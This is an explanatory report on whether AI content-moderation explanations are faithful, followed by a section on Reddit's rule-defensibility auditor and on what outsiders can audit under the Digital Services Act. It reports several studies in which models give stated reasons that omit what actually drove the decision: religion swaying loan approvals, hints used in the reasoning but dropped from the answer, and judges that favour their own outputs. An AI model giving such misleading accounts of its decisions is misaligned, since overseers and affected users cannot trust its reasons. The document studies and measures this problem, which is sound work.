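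There is some reason to trust a model's reasoning more on hard cases. According to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, but models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) examines how this depends on task difficulty by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether they affect what the model writes next. Davidson didn't run such a test, so it is unclear whether the extra reasoning about equally offensive posts changed any decisions.

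Reasoning may make little difference in chatbot filters, which use similar methods. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that generating a filter's reasoning again almost never changed the verdict, and concludes that the verdict is fixed before the reasoning begins. That result alone is weak evidence, because a filter that did depend on its reasoning could also reach the same verdict each time. It is more convincing that models trained to give a verdict without reasoning did just as well. The filters therefore don't seem to need the reasoning on current tests, though those tests may be too easy.

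### Changing the input and checking the explanation

In the most common test of faithfulness, researchers change something in the input. If the decision changes too, they check whether the explanation mentions what they changed.

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) trained models to insert words that would change another model's answer. In one example, the second model read that a man was wearing a black suit and had to say whether this contradicted the sentence "A tall person in a suit." It answered that the two were neutral. When the sentence became "A tall person in a blue suit", the model correctly answered that there was a contradiction, but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the word "blue", which had changed the answer.

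The test found unfaithful explanations of this sort for 37% to 59% of items, depending on the dataset, in the worst of the four model designs. The models were small, and the figures are now mainly of historical interest. Atanasova and colleagues also warned against treating the figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness, since the test detects only one kind and depends on finding words that change the answer. An inserted word might also affect the answer indirectly, by changing which other parts of the input the model uses.

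In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Brauner and colleagues (2023) altered the model's reasoning instead of its input, for example by cutting the reasoning short. If the answer stays the same after a cut, the model may not have needed the missing part. Models varied widely between tasks in how much they relied on their reasoning, and more capable models often relied on it less.

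In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure how well a model's stated reasons explain its decisions. They asked GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, personality and skills, but never gender.

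For each concept in a question, such as gender or age, the measure compares two quantities. The causal effect, CE, is how much the model's answers change when the concept changes. The explanation-implied effect, EE, is how often the explanations present that concept as an influence. Faithfulness on question *x* is the correlation between the two across all the concepts:

*F*(*x*) = corr(CE, EE)

Here are invented figures for the landlord comment, with the change in the probability of removal as a simple measure of the causal effect:

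| Feature | Change in probability of removal | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Call for violence | 0.50 | 95% |
| Author's name | 0.30 | 0% |
| Swearing | 0.05 | 40% |

Although the correlation is 0.52, the explanations never cite the second most important influence, and they often cite one that hardly matters. Matton and colleagues rightly argue that knowing what explanations leave out is at least as useful as a faithfulness score. A platform that found this pattern could hide authors' names from the model.

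A test can also start from the explanation. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factor that the reasoning presents as decisive and checking whether the decision changes as the reasoning implies. If the landlord comment becomes "Someone should report that landlord", the system should leave it up. This test catches reasons that played no part in the decision, but it can miss influences that the model left out. The landlord notice would probably pass because the call for violence did matter, and only changing the name would reveal the name's influence.

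Passing both tests doesn't prove that an explanation describes what happened inside the model. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) raises the concern that the tests may show only that a model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) points out that tests of a whole explanation don't show which of its steps the answer depends on. Consistency would still be valuable to a platform, because moderators can use explanations that reliably predict what a system will do when a post changes, even if the system's computation is quite different from what they describe.

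### Hidden influences in newer models

Researchers can miss an influence they never thought to test for. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such influences in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They used one language model to suggest factors that might affect a decision and to write two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. They then looked for factors that shifted a second model's decisions consistently in one direction, so that random reversals would cancel out. They counted a factor as hidden if the second model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision reversed.

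One study tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected a loan application, then approved a version with an added sentence about the applicant's religion. The applicant's debts and income were the same both times. Claude's explanation for the rejection was that the level of debt was too serious a concern, and its explanation for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the debt. Neither explanation mentioned religion, and each would look reasonable to someone who saw only one of them.

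Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or roughly 90 extra approvals. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. However, models often did cite the factors that influenced them. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any consistent shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. For instance, it may be proper for an author's race to affect the decision when a post contains a reclaimed slur.

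*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) applies a similar comparison to hate speech, giving models sentences that differ only in the group they name. One model recognised "I really am just going to murder that trans person" as a hateful threat, but missed the hate in the same sentence about another group, calling it a "hyperbolic expression of frustration targeting an individual". When DeepSeek, GLM or Hy4 missed hateful statements about women, they denied that the statement targeted a group or treated it as a personal matter in 56–73% of their explanations. They did so in at most 7% of their explanations for the same sentences about other groups.

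Those percentages exaggerate the difference in reasoning, because they compare explanations of missed violations with explanations of correct decisions. A model that has decided a sentence isn't hate speech will naturally explain why no group is under attack. The stronger evidence is that the decision changed with the group. A policy could reasonably treat a threat against one person as hate speech or as an ordinary threat, but it should do the same for a woman as for a trans person. A moderator who read the explanations one at a time might find each of them acceptable.

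### From the chain of thought to the removal notice

Users normally see a notice, not the chain of thought, and the notice may leave out influences that the reasoning mentions. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 cases the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and the visible answer for words connected with the hint:

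| Where the hint words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

For gpt-oss-120b, the model on which OpenAI's moderation model is based, the words appeared in 93% of the chains of thought and in none of the 819 visible answers. The equivalent in moderation would be a model that considers an author's earlier suspension in its reasoning but cites only the post in its notice.

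The study doesn't show how often that happens. Its questions were academic, and its word search is crude. A model that wrote "the professor's view is irrelevant" would count as mentioning the hint, even though it had dismissed the hint. OpenAI has also trained its moderation model further, and this behavior may have changed. But the gap is large enough that a platform should compare its notices with the model's reasoning, not just check that they sound plausible.

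Models can also give different kinds of reasons before and after a decision. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) studies trolley problems, in which someone must choose whom to save. Models appealed more to duties when reasoning before the choice and more to consequences when explaining it afterwards. If moderation models do the same, a system might remove a post because it breaks a duty to respect people, then tell the user that the post could lead to harm. The user could then prove that harm was unlikely without addressing the reason the post was removed.

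### Grading the reasoning separately from the outcome

Since people can reasonably reach different conclusions about a moral dilemma, some researchers grade a model's reasoning rather than its conclusion. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. Each criterion covers one thing that good reasoning should include or avoid, and has a weight from −3 to 3. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judges whether the reasoning meets each criterion.

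To check that the criteria didn't favour one side, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions to 30 dilemmas. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A similar test for moderation could give high marks to careful arguments both for removing the councillor's video and for leaving it up.

The 14 models tested met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. Part of the gap may arise because a model can avoid harmful advice by saying little, while weighing considerations takes more work. The models are also more than a year old. The low score still matters for moderation, because proportionality requires this kind of weighing.

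MoReBench grades what a model writes but doesn't test whether the writing produced the decision. Some companies provide only summaries of their models' reasoning, and Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) warn in *MoReBench*, their article about the benchmark, that a summary can hide illogical steps. Without correcting for length, scores for models' reasoning correlated only weakly (0.21) with scores for their final responses. A platform that tested only the reasoning could therefore misjudge the quality of its notices.

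Impressive moral language is even weaker evidence. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) classified more than 600 responses to six dilemmas from 13 models, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' responses, compared with about 20% of people's. The models' stages barely varied from one dilemma to another. Most models' choices broadly fitted their reasons, but some models, including gpt-oss-120b, gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages.

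Kasat and colleagues suspect that training has taught models to sound like mature moral reasoners. They concede that this explanation may be circular, since companies train models to use the same kind of language that earns a high stage on Kohlberg's scale, and that their study can't establish the cause. The mismatch between reasons and choices is also hard to interpret, because Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, and two people at the same stage could make opposite choices. The safe conclusion for moderation is that a notice that appeals to everyone's dignity is no more likely to reflect how the model made its decision than one that cites a specific rule.

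### Moral judgment inside the model

Researchers can also look for the causes of a decision inside a model. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied 14 small open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs involve morality, and others prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. They gave a model one phrase and replaced the output of one of its attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier words) with that head's output for the other phrase. They then measured how far the model's judgment moved.

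The attention heads that affected moral judgments affected the other judgments about as much. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other pairs, was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. On a separate set of moral scenarios, removing these heads reduced the difference between the models' ratings of acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37–39%, compared with 1–3% for removing ten random heads.

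When asked what kind of standard a phrase involved, the models still favoured the same answer as human annotators 81–92% of the time, so they don't seem to confuse cruelty with bad manners. But someone who looks inside a moderation model to verify that it removed a post as harmful, and not merely rude, may find no separate "harm" component to check. Liga and colleagues also found that many internal features that seemed to represent morality mostly responded to the word "morally". Similarly, a feature that is active whenever a policy contains the word "hateful" might reveal little about the post. The study didn't cover moderation or the largest models, so both points are only suggestions about what researchers might find there.

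### Does faithfulness matter if the justification is sound?

There is a good case that it doesn't matter whether the stated reasons caused the decision. The user who posted the landlord comment can contest the removal on its stated grounds, perhaps by showing that the words are a quotation from a film. If the comment does call for violence and the policy forbids that, the platform was entitled to remove it, whatever happened inside the model. Appeal courts similarly examine a judge's written reasons without trying to find out what the judge was privately thinking. Checking whether the written rules support a decision also requires only a sound justification. And a complete account of the cause, covering billions of parameters, would be useless to the user.

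The opposing argument is that individual notices can give sound justifications without revealing bias across many posts. Suppose two groups each post 1,000 comments that break the rule against calls for violence, and the system removes 900 from the first group and 600 from the second because commenters' names influence its decisions. All 1,500 notices give a sound justification, and any appeal disputing it would fail. Yet members of the first group are one and a half times as likely to lose a comment for the same offence, and the people the second group threatens get less protection.

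The problem is worse for borderline posts, because a capable model can write a sound justification for either decision. Something like the author's name can then decide the outcome while the justification remains sound. Claude's two accounts of the same debts show how easily this can happen. Asking for a good justification therefore does almost nothing to prevent bias on these posts.

An unfaithful notice can also mislead the person who receives it. If a system removes a post largely because it is in dialect, but the notice cites a swear word, the user may stop swearing and still have their next post removed. Laws that require platforms to give reasons would do little to help this user if the stated reasons weren't why the system removed the post.

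A sound justification is usually enough to settle whether one clear violation should have been removed, but it can't settle whether the system treats people equally. To find that out, a platform needs to compare decisions on matched posts. It can change the name on a few thousand comments and compare how many are removed under each name, without relying on the model's explanations. If the name matters, more honest notices would help users complain, but the platform would still have to stop the name from affecting the decisions.

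## Judging decisions by whether the rules support them

A platform can also check whether its written rules justify each decision, without asking what a human moderator decided. In April 2026, O'Herlihy and Català, at the discussion site Reddit, proposed a way to do this on a large scale. One model moderates posts, and a second model, the auditor, checks whether each decision follows from the rules.

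Volunteers in each of Reddit's more than 100,000 communities write their own rules on top of the site's, so a post that one community welcomes may be forbidden in another. Moderators of the same community also disagree. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million entries in the moderation logs of 24 communities and found that one case in seven was disputed. A test based on labels can count a decision as an error even though the rules allow it, which O'Herlihy and Català call the "Agreement Trap".

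### Three levels and two indices

The auditor assigns each decision to one of three levels. It also answers a separate yes-or-no question about whether the rules would support the opposite decision. The last column shows how often it answered yes in repeated audits of a random sample:

| Level | Meaning | Rules also support the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robustly defensible | The rules support the decision and rule out the opposite | 2–3% |
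| 2. Plausibly defensible | The rules can support the decision, but they are open to interpretation | 59–61% |
| 3. Indefensible | The decision does not follow from the rules | 86–91% |

Two figures summarise the results:

Defensibility Index = decisions at level 1 or 2 / all decisions

Ambiguity Index = decisions whose opposite the rules would also support / all decisions

It helps to have both the Defensibility Index and the Ambiguity Index. Suppose a community's only rule is that moderators may remove any post they like. That rule supports every decision to remove a post or leave it up, so the Defensibility Index is 100%. But the Ambiguity Index is also 100%, because the rule allows either decision on any post.

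The last row of the table shows a flaw in the Ambiguity Index. If the rules clearly require removal and the system leaves the post up, the rules support the opposite decision, but the case is not ambiguous. In the random sample, 7.7% of decisions were indefensible and the Ambiguity Index was about 22%, so roughly 7 of those 22 percentage points came from decisions the auditor had rejected. O'Herlihy and Català think that a strong rule supports both actions in these cases, but it is hard to see how the decision could then be indefensible.

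### One question on r/AskReddit

The community r/AskReddit, where people post questions for anyone to answer, has a rule headed "No questions seeking professional advice". Suppose someone asks, "Lawyers of Reddit, what should everyone check before signing a lease?" and the moderation model proposes to remove the question. The auditor receives the question, the rules, some of the community's past decisions and the proposed removal. It then fills in a form, here with invented answers:

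| Field | Auditor's answer |
|---|---|
| Rule cited | Rule 8: No questions seeking professional advice |
| Weight of precedent | Medium |
| Reasoning | The question asks lawyers what to do before signing a contract, so it seeks legal advice. |
| Do the rules also support the opposite? | Yes |
| Level | 2 |

The opposite decision is reasonable because the person describes no legal problem of their own and may just want to hear lawyers' stories.

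The order of the fields matters because a language model bases each answer on what it has already written. The auditor has to cite a rule before it chooses a level, which makes it harder to rely on a general impression. But it reads the proposed decision first, so it may pick a rule to fit that decision. It can also cite a real rule that does not support the decision.

O'Herlihy and Català also turn the auditor's word probabilities into a score, the Probabilistic Defensibility Signal, without running the audit again:

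*S* = e^(0.629*λ* − 0.011*H* − 0.360*q*)

Here *λ* is the logarithm of the probability the auditor gave to its chosen level, *H* is the auditor's uncertainty about the weight of precedent, and *q* is the probability of a yes answer to the question about the opposite decision. If the auditor chooses level 2 with probability 0.9 and *H* is negligible, *S* is 0.90 when *q* is 0.1 and 0.70 when *q* is 0.8.

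The score is more informative than the model's ordinary confidence, which was between 0.95 and 0.99 whether or not the model agreed with the human label. However, O'Herlihy and Català chose the weights to predict the auditor's levels, and *S* still averaged about 0.71 for decisions that the auditor called indefensible. A score of 0.71 therefore does not mean that a decision has a 71% chance of being defensible.

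### What the audit found

The random sample contained 26,902 decisions from 398 communities. The moderation model's F1 against human labels was 45.7%, and its Defensibility Index was 92.3%. The auditor found the model's decision to leave the post up defensible in about 80% of the apparent missed violations. About 6% of the decisions that matched the human label were indefensible.

The 80% figure could mean that the rules often allow either outcome. It could also mean that moderators removed posts for reasons outside the rules, or that the auditor is too lenient. O'Herlihy and Català point out that removing a post requires a rule that authorises it, while leaving it up requires only that it breaks no rule. An auditor that doesn't recognise a coded insult will therefore judge that the rules support leaving it up.

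Researchers could distinguish these explanations by auditing the human removals of the same posts. If most of those removals are defensible too, the rules allow either decision. If most are indefensible, either the moderators are ignoring their own rules or the auditor is misreading the posts.

The 6% figure may be more useful, because a test based on labels can't detect these cases. Suppose a moderator removes a tedious post that no rule forbids, and the model has learned to remove tedious posts too. The label test counts this as a success. The audit should identify it as a removal that no rule supports, and the moderators can then restore the post or write a rule that forbids it.

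### Approving everything

F1 and the Defensibility Index measure different things, so the 46.6-point gap between them is weaker evidence than it looks. The index has the same weakness as plain accuracy, because it counts every harmless post left up as a success. Suppose 27 of 1,000 posts are violations, the share Majumdar and colleagues found in random Bluesky posts. For simplicity, suppose also that every post has one correct decision and every label is right.

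| | Approves everything | Tries to moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 0 | 24 |
| Violations missed | 27 | 3 |
| Permitted posts removed | 0 | 30 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Defensibility Index | 97.3% | 96.7% |

The system that does nothing has the higher Defensibility Index. The other system's index is 37 points above its F1, although no rule in this example is ambiguous and no label is wrong. So a large gap between the two measures doesn't show that the labels are wrong.

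People published more than 2.2 billion posts and comments on Reddit in the second half of 2025, and moderators and administrators removed more than 150 million, or about 7%. A system that approved everything would score about 93% even if none of those 150 million approvals were defensible, slightly higher than the 92.3% in the study. If the auditor classified 80% of those approvals as defensible, as it did with the apparent missed violations, the score would be nearly 99%. The audited sample may have contained more violations than ordinary traffic, in which case approving everything would score lower on that sample.

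Platforms can avoid this problem by reporting the index separately for removals and for posts left up. They should also report it for posts that human moderators removed, as O'Herlihy and Català in effect do with their 80% figure. That figure isn't inflated by the huge number of harmless posts, but it still depends on whether the auditor is right.

### The same rules at three lengths

O'Herlihy and Català's best experiment uses 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit, whose moderators have refined their rules for more than a decade. The auditor judged the same decisions three times, first with only the rules' headings, then with the headings and the short descriptions from the community's sidebar, and finally with the full text from its wiki, including exceptions and worked examples.

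| Rule text | Defensibility Index | Ambiguity Index | Indefensible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | 97.4% | 18.2% | 962 |
| With descriptions | 98.0% | 8.8% | 757 |
| Full text | 98.1% | 7.4% | 722 |

The short descriptions accounted for most of the improvement. The effect was greatest for removals, whose Ambiguity Index fell from 32.0% to 10.2%, while the share at level 1 rose from 48.5% to 74.6%. In the lease example, a sentence extending the rule to general legal tips would make removal robustly defensible, and one exempting general questions would make it indefensible.

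This is good evidence that much apparent ambiguity comes from reading only the headings. The auditor, the posts and the decisions stayed the same, so only the rule text can explain a change this large. The Defensibility Index hardly moved, which suggests that the extra text didn't just make it easier for the auditor to justify any decision. But r/AskReddit is only one community, and its moderators presumably wrote many of the exceptions in response to earlier disputes. A newer community's rules might fit its decisions less well.

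The experiment also left every decision unchanged, so nobody who posted on r/AskReddit was treated any better or worse. A platform could add definitions to its policy and report a lower Ambiguity Index while moderating much as before, because the definitions may change only a model's justifications, as they did in Chance and Chang's test.

### Automating only where the rules are clear

O'Herlihy and Català also use the two indices to decide where software may act alone. They sorted 270 communities into three groups:

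| Group | Communities | Average Defensibility Index | Average Ambiguity Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned Autonomy | 165 | 96.8% | 7.0% |
| Normative Complexity | 65 | 92.2% | 23.0% |
| Policy Gaps | 40 | 67.7% | 36.0% |

In the Normative Complexity group, the model usually makes defensible decisions, but the community's rules leave a lot open to interpretation. Retraining the model wouldn't help much there, and the moderators would have to clarify their rules.

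The "Governance Gate" allows automated enforcement only in communities with at least 25 audited decisions, a Defensibility Index of at least 90% and an Ambiguity Index of at most 15%. Human moderators handle the rest. With the gate, 78.6% of decisions would be automated, and 2.72% of those would be indefensible, compared with 5.66% without it.

O'Herlihy and Català report this as a 64.9% reduction in risk, but a fall from 5.66% to 2.72% is a reduction of about 52%. They may also be counting the decisions the gate hands to people as a reduction in risk. Decisions that were both automated and indefensible would then make up about 2.1% of all decisions (78.6% of 2.72%), which is still only a 62% reduction. This method would overstate the benefit of any gate, because one that excluded a random fifth of decisions would appear to reduce risk by a fifth, even though the remaining automated decisions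 were no better.

The ambiguity limit accounts for most of the exclusions. With that limit at 15%, raising the minimum Defensibility Index from 85% to 90% excluded no further communities. A stricter gate, with a minimum index of 95% and an ambiguity limit of 10%, would reduce the indefensible share only to 2.36%, while the share of communities that qualify would fall from 77.4% to 62.7%.

Twenty-five decisions are too few to establish that a community is safe to automate. If a fifth of the system's decisions in a community are indefensible, a random sample of 25 still has about a 10% chance of containing two or fewer indefensible ones and so meeting the 90% requirement. But a higher minimum would exclude more small communities, and only 270 of the 4,565 communities in the data had at least 25 decisions.

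Sorting whole communities is also crude, because even a community with vague rules receives obvious spam that software could remove, and some posts need a person to judge them however good the rules are. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* describes sorting individual cases instead, so that models decide the easy ones and give human experts reasons to consider in the hard ones. A platform could sort both communities and cases, for example by sending level 2 decisions to a moderator even in communities that pass the gate.

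Reddit has since begun offering moderators this general kind of automation. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, describes Rules Hub, an optional tool in which a language model judges whether a post violates the "intent" of a community's rule. Moderators choose whether the tool reports suspected violations or removes them, and they can try a rule on old posts first. Reddit tested the tool in more than 700 communities but doesn't consider it ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. According to The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), the company won't change existing enforcement until it has tested the replacements with moderators. This caution resembles the gate, but neither article reports that Reddit uses the gate itself.

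### Can one model audit another?

The auditor is a language model, so the indices may measure its opinions rather than the rules. In the part of the study that set the weights for *S*, the same small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was both moderator and auditor.

Models can judge their own work too leniently. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models to judge outputs against criteria that a program could check. On coding tasks, most models were more likely to pass a failed output if it was their own. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed outputs as those of unrelated models. The effect was usually small for simple instructions such as "no commas".

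A model's preference for its own output may not matter much on Reddit, because the auditor sees only a decision to remove or approve, with no writing style to recognise. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested a similar case, in which ten models judged lists of story requirements that models had picked from a shared pool. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each list, but returned when a list was labelled as the judge's own, even falsely. So a platform shouldn't tell the auditor which model made a decision.

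Hiding a decision's source from the auditor doesn't help when the auditor and the moderation model share a flaw, such as mistaking insults for jokes. The proposed decision can also influence the auditor, regardless of who made it. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges checked whether a program had moved 200 rows of data. Both confirmed that it had, but the one given a false hint from a supposed expert still failed the program.

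O'Herlihy and Català give four replies to the charge of circularity. The first is that if the auditor merely preferred the moderation model's decisions, it would rate them low, whereas it defended about 80% of the apparent missed violations. But an auditor that favoured the model would defend its decisions, so this result is what the critic would expect.

Their second reply is that people agree with the auditor. In a survey, 121 people rated how defensible 30 decisions were, and their ratings correlated at 0.66 with the auditor's. This is encouraging, but with only 30 cases the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 0.8. The sample is also too small to show whether the auditor does worse on particular kinds of content.

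People don't always agree about which decision a rule supports. When two models disagreed about a post, Majumdar and colleagues had two members of their team judge which model's decision had better support in Bluesky's policy. Their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.25), and it was about the same (0.27) when they judged which decision was better. When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the two team members agreed about the support 60% of the time and about the better decision 40% of the time. So asking which decision the rules support may reduce disagreement in some cases, but it doesn't eliminate it.

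The third and most convincing reply is the r/AskReddit experiment. An auditor that only expressed its own preferences should have produced the same results with every version of the rules. The experiment shows that the rule text affects the auditor's results, but not that the auditor interprets the text correctly.

The last reply is that cases with a high Ambiguity Index also have unstable scores when the auditor judges them repeatedly. O'Herlihy and Català ran the audit 1,000 times on each of 100 contested cases. Even at the lowest randomness setting, 44 cases were judged defensible in some runs and indefensible in others, with the less common verdict appearing in at least 10% of runs. Cases chosen beforehand as likely to flip remained about 1.5 to 1.6 times as unstable as the others when the researchers raised the randomness tenfold. They conclude that unclear rules, rather than chance,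 cause most of the instability. But an unfamiliar slang word could produce the same pattern, because it would confuse the model every time.

Adding more auditors helps only if they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that majority voting among model judges is unreliable for this reason, and that even a strong judge changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of two answers was reversed. Pombal and colleagues found that a committee of five models from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. A better test of the Reddit method would have an auditor from another company judge removal and approval separately, without being shown which one the system had chosen. Moderators from each community could then check a few hundred of the results.

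### A decision can follow from a bad rule

Even a perfect auditor would show only that a decision follows from the rules. If a community bans every image of injury, removing the photograph of the bleeding man is robustly defensible and leaving it up is indefensible. If the community's other rules are equally clear, the community will pass the gate, and software will enforce the ban on every photograph of an injury.

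A rule against "gratuitous" violence would let the photograph stay up, but it has a larger penumbra of unclear cases and so a higher Ambiguity Index. Moderators who want automation therefore have a reason to replace it with the total ban. O'Herlihy and Català don't recommend this. Moderators could instead write careful exceptions, as those of r/AskReddit have done, but good exceptions take years of argument, so a one-sentence ban is easier to write.

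The audit covers part of the legality requirement in the Article 19 test, because it checks whether a written rule authorises the decision and how much discretion the rule leaves. It doesn't check whether the rule has a legitimate aim or whether a milder measure would be enough.

A decision can also follow from a good rule and still defeat the rule's purpose. *Collective Intelligence Online* (Abonizio, 2026) describes healthy communities as putting shared purpose above rigid rule-following. One example is a community that bans self-promotion except on "Promo Friday". Suppose that on a Tuesday someone asks for help with a spreadsheet, and a member replies with a link to a free tool she wrote. The rule supports removing her reply, but it exists to keep out advertisers, and she is helping. If an earlier moderator made an exception, that precedent might cover her case, but the audit would count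 the first exception against the moderator who made it.

Neumann and colleagues object that a model "can only look backward". In this audit, the model uses existing rules and past decisions. Chance and Chang similarly argue that a transparent policy makes moderation failures correctable, but that correcting them takes contextual judgment that added definitions can't provide.

A defender of the method could reply that users are entitled to have the published rules applied to them, and that whoever writes the rules should decide whether they are good. This is fair if someone does review the rules. The audit can help by identifying cases where the system applied a rule correctly and people still rejected the result. If moderators keep restoring photographs whose removal the auditor rates at level 1, retraining the model won't help, and the community should reconsider the ban. If they keep restoring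 posts whose removal was at level 3, the system is misapplying the rule, which may itself be fine. For level 2 removals, the moderators can choose the interpretation they want and add it to the rule.

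## What outsiders can check

Reddit could audit its own decisions because it holds the posts, the rules and the moderation logs. A regulator, a researcher or a user whose post was removed usually has much less information.

### Three things to audit

An audit can examine whether a platform applied its rules correctly, whether its process was fair, or whether the values built into the rules are acceptable. Each takes different evidence:

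| What the audit examines | Evidence it needs | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Application of the rules | A random sample of posts, both removed and left up, with their context and the policy in force at the time | The platform |
| Fairness of the process | Notices, appeal records, and decisions on matched posts by different people | Mostly the platform, though users have their own notices |
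| Values | The policy, internal guidance, thresholds and penalties, and the reasons for them | The public has the policy, and the platform has the rest |

Removed posts are especially hard to get, and outsiders sometimes learn about errors only from a leak. EFF reports that, according to documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, Meta's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77% of the time. EFF doesn't explain what the 77% is a share of, but it is presumably deletions, because a system that deleted 77% of all non-violent Arabic posts would have removed most of the Arabic on Facebook. Anyone with the underlying sample could easily check this.

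Outsiders can gather some evidence about fairness by posting the same comment under different names, as in the example about the landlord. But testing a rule against threats this way means publishing threats, and a few hundred test posts can't cover every rule and language.

To judge whether a platform's values are acceptable, people have to read its rules and argue about them, because more data won't settle the question. This is difficult when some rules are secret, like Meta's guidance on posts about migrants that don't specify how many they mean. The values are mostly the companies' own. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms, rather than removing content that someone had reported as illegal.

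### How many decisions an auditor has to review

Suppose an auditor wants to estimate the share *p* of a platform's removals that are wrongful, to within a margin *e*. For 95% confidence, the number of removals to review is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

If 1% of removals are wrongful and the margin of error is 0.2 percentage points, the sample size *n* is about 9,500 for one rule in one language. The European Union has 24 official languages, so an auditor checking ten rules in all of them needs 240 samples, or nearly 2.3 million reviews. At two minutes per review, this would take about 40 people a year.

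The reviewers also have to be very accurate. If 1% of removals are wrong and reviewers mistakenly reject 2% of the correct ones, they will report an error rate of about 3%, and a larger sample won't fix that.

Missed violations are much harder to measure, because the auditor has to find them first. If 0.1% of posts are violations, a random sample of 9,500 posts contains about ten. If the platform removed six of those ten, its recall in the sample is 60%, but its true recall could plausibly be from 31% to 83%. Measuring recall to within five percentage points takes about 370 violations, and therefore about 370,000 posts.

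In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) propose stratified sampling to reduce the number of posts reviewers must check. A classifier groups posts by score, and reviewers check a larger share of the high-scoring posts, where violations are more common. The auditor then weights each group's results by the group's share of all posts. The method was efficient in a simulation, and the researchers also tried it on part of Reddit.

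The method depends on how well the classifier sorts. Suppose a million posts contain 1,000 violations, and 900 of those are among the 10,000 highest-scoring posts. Reviewing 4,000 of those 10,000 will turn up about 360 violations, enough for a good estimate. The other 990,000 posts contain only 100 violations, so a sample of 5,500 will probably include one or none, and the auditor will estimate that this group has 180 violations or none. Violations end up in this group because the classifier doesn't recognise them. They may be coded insults, for example, which the platform's own system is likely to miss too.

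### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act gives outsiders in the European Union several kinds of evidence:

- **Reasons.** When a platform restricts a post or an account, it must tell the user what it did, which facts it relied on, whether it used automation, which rule applies and why, and how to contest the decision. As *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains, online platforms also submit these statements to a public database, without personal data.
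- **Error rates.** Platforms must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. A common template, in use since July 2025, asks for accuracy, precision and recall, and for the method of calculation. Very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union, must break the figures down by language.
- **Risk assessments.** Very large platforms must assess how their services affect fundamental rights and elections, and how they contribute to the spread of illegal content.
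- **Independent audits.** Outside firms such as KPMG and EY check very large platforms' compliance.
- **Appeals.** Users can complain to the platform and then take the dispute to a certified independent body, whose decisions are not binding.
- **Researcher access.** Approved researchers can request data from very large platforms to study these risks.

The eight largest social media platforms submitted 630 million statements of reasons to the public database in the second half of 2025. A statement helps the person who receives it, but the database doesn't contain the posts, so researchers can't tell whether a post broke the rule. The stated reason also may not be what produced the decision.

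Risk assessments come closest to examining a platform's values, because they cover fundamental rights. But the platform writes its own assessment and pays for the audit. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) cites research that found these audits need more robust methods and more independent oversight.

Researchers' access to platform data could provide the missing posts. The European Commission calls their current access "unprecedented", but *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) cites earlier work that found substantial barriers to it. Both descriptions may be right, since researchers had very little access before.

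### Checking the published figures against each other

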